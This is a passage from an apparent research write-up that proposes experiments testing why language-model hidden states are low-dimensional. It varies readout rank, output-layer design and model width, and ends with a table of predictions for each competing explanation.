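Keeping 98.5% of the variance changes the top token from "cup" to "glass" in one prompt, and the top token changes in one in eight prompts overall. Keeping only the other 1.5% leaves "cup" in first place but changes the distribution ten times as much, measured by KL divergence. A real experiment should therefore plot both the share of prompts whose top token changes and the KL divergence, and should show how both vary between prompts, since averages can hide a minority of large changes.

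If all predictions use the same narrow region, the best curve should be close to zero by about k = 20 on any mixture of text. Under the prompt explanation, a small k should be enough for similar prompts, but the necessary k should grow as the prompts become more varied. If the weighting by variance is responsible, the necessary k should be far above the participation ratio even for similar prompts.

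Xu measured one end of this curve by removing up to 20% of the directions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot came close to testing the rest when they trained low-rank heads on frozen states. The heads' loss rose once the rank fell below about 1,000, so the curve for varied text will probably not be near zero at k = 20. The full experiment would show whether a much smaller k is enough within a single kind of text.

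### Measuring states behind heads of different rank

The eight public models from Godey and Artzi share the same layers and differ only in the rank of the output head, which ranges from 32 to 4,096. Researchers could therefore use them to test whether the head's rank causes the narrow region, without training new models. They would run all eight on the same 100,000 varied contexts and measure the dimension of the states after each of the six layers.

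The experiment should measure the dimension of both the whole final state and the part that the head reads. A head of rank 32 reads only 32 of the state's 4,096 directions. No later layer reads the others, so variation in them can affect the prediction only through the length that the normalization divides by. The part that the head reads has at most 32 dimensions in that model, whichever explanation is correct. The whole state has no such limit, so its dimension is a better guide to whether the head has shaped the layers below it.

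If the output layer sets the dimension of the states, that dimension should rise with the layer's rank. A steady rise across all eight models would be unlikely to occur by chance, since eight unrelated values have a 1 in 40,320 chance of falling in increasing order. If the prompts set the dimension, it should be about the same in all eight models. Under the measurement explanation, the participation ratio could also be constant, but the number of directions needed for prediction should rise with the rank.

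A constant dimension below 20 would also fit the strictest form of Guda's claim, since even the narrowest head has room for 20 directions. However, the rank-32 model's poor predictions already count against that form.

The main confounding factor is model quality. The rank-32 model's states might have fewer dimensions only because it has learned less. Comparing models at equal loss would remove this difference. This is easier for neighboring ranks, but the published checkpoints don't allow it for ranks 32 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, and the first listed checkpoints come at 1.3 billion. Repeating the missing part of training would take about 6% of a full run.

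Each rank also has finished checkpoints at about 5.6, 8.5 and 11.1 billion tokens, so one can follow how the dimension changes during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a useful control for comparing checkpoints, which decodes one checkpoint's normalized final state with another checkpoint's output layer. Because the state stays the same, any change in the logits comes from the output layer. A linear probe separately measures what information the state holds. Swapping output layers makes sense between checkpoints of one model, but not between models of different rank, because separately trained networks store information along different directions.

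### Training matched models with different output layers

Changing only the head's rank leaves the readout linear. Guda suggests that prediction might be less constrained with a nonlinear, recurrent or multi-step readout, and the argument also relies on normalization. A full test would therefore cross three output layers with the presence or absence of the final normalization:

| Output layer | Prediction from the state h |
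|---|---|
| Linear | softmax(Wh) |
| Mixture | weighted average of several softmax distributions |
| Nonlinear | softmax(W₂φ(W₁h)), where W₁ expands h to 4d numbers and φ is a nonlinear function |

The models without final normalization would divide the hidden state by a fixed number instead of its own length from the first training step. Baroni and colleagues made this change only after ordinary training.

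The six designs need the same data in the same order, the same layers and several random seeds. Murugan used five paired seeds in a test of the backward signal, and five seeds per design would mean 30 training runs here. Small models would be enough for a first attempt. The nonlinear output layer adds parameters and a computation step, so another control should have a linear output layer and one additional MLP layer of the same size. The designs should again be compared at equal loss, because a better output layer might change the states only by speeding up training.

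If Guda's argument is right, the states should be narrow in the model with both a linear readout and normalization, and wider when either is missing. If the prompt explanation is right, the dimension should be the same in all six designs. If the measurement explanation is right, predictions should depend on many directions in all six designs, though the participation ratio may differ between them, for instance because a few coordinates grow very large in some.

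If the states widened with a different output layer, the cause could be the logits the new layer can produce or the gradient it sends back. Training more models that compute ordinary logits but receive an altered gradient, as Murugan did, would separate these two causes.

### Training one family at many widths

The claim that the region stays narrow in wider models rests on a correlation of 0.27 among ten models, which differ in much besides width. A standard formula gives the number of models needed to detect a true correlation ρ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level:

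n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(ρ))² + 3

For ρ = 0.5, artanh(ρ) is 0.549 and n is just over 29, so the study needs about 30 models. Ten models would give only about a 31% chance of detecting such a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.27, the study would need more than 100 models.

Thirty models trained for this experiment could be more informative than 30 public ones. They would have six widths, doubling from 256 to 8,192, with five random seeds at each width. If the dimension grew with the square root of width, it would increase 5.7-fold over this 32-fold range, compared with 1.7-fold over the range Guda tested.

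Estimating the exponent b in dimension ∝ widthᵇ would also be better than testing for a correlation, because a correlation depends on the range of widths and on unrelated differences between models. If models of equal width differed in dimension by about 20%, similar to the variation among Guda's ten models, this design would estimate b to within about 0.06, which is precise enough to distinguish a constant dimension (b = 0) from one that grows with the square root of width (b = 0.5).

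All models should have the same depth, tokenizer and training text. The seven Pythia models that Xu tested have widths from 512 to 4,096 and could serve for a pilot study, but their depth also varies. The main difficulty is the compute required, since the layers of the widest model would have about 1,000 times as many parameters as those of the narrowest. Training fewer seeds at the largest widths would avoid most of this compute but lose some precision. Wider models also learn more from the same text, so the comparison should include checkpoints with equal loss.

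Each model's states should also be measured before training, when the readout can't yet have shaped the layers because no training signal has passed through it. If the states are already as narrow as they are after training, the readout explanation fails. The prompts should end in many different tokens, because an untrained network's state at the last position depends heavily on the last token. Prompts that all end in "Final answer:" would produce similar states whatever came before.

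If the readout is responsible, the dimension should be small and constant across widths after training, but not before. If the prompts are responsible, it should also be constant across widths, but should rise with the variety of the prompts at every width. If the weighting by variance is responsible, the participation ratio may stay constant while the number of directions needed for prediction grows with width.

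### Predictions for each experiment

In the table, "ratio" means the participation ratio, and "k" means the number of directions that must be kept for the prediction to stay nearly the same.

| Experiment | Origin and status | Readout explanation | Prompt explanation | Measurement explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the prediction direction | Proposed by Guda; only a variance-ordered control run | Steepest folding gradient for the predicted token | Same gradient for any direction that varies by prompt | Same gradient for any direction that varies by prompt |
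| Add more and more varied prompts | New; Guda varied the items in small sets | Ratio stays below about 20 | Ratio rises with each new kind of text | Ratio may stay low, but other counts are far higher |
| Keep only k directions | New; Xu removed up to 20% of directions | k is about 20 for any text | k is small for similar prompts and grows with variety | k is far above the ratio, even for similar prompts |
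| Compare heads of different rank | New; the models are public | Dimension rises with the head's rank | Dimension is the same at every rank | Ratio may be constant, but k rises with rank |
| Train different output layers | New; Guda suggested that nonlinear readouts might differ | States are narrow only with a linear readout and normalization | Dimension is the same in all six designs | Ratio may differ, but k is large in all six |
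| Train one family at many widths | Guda asked for wider models; the design is new | Narrow at every width after training, but not before | Constant across widths, but higher for varied prompts | Ratio may be constant, but k grows with width |
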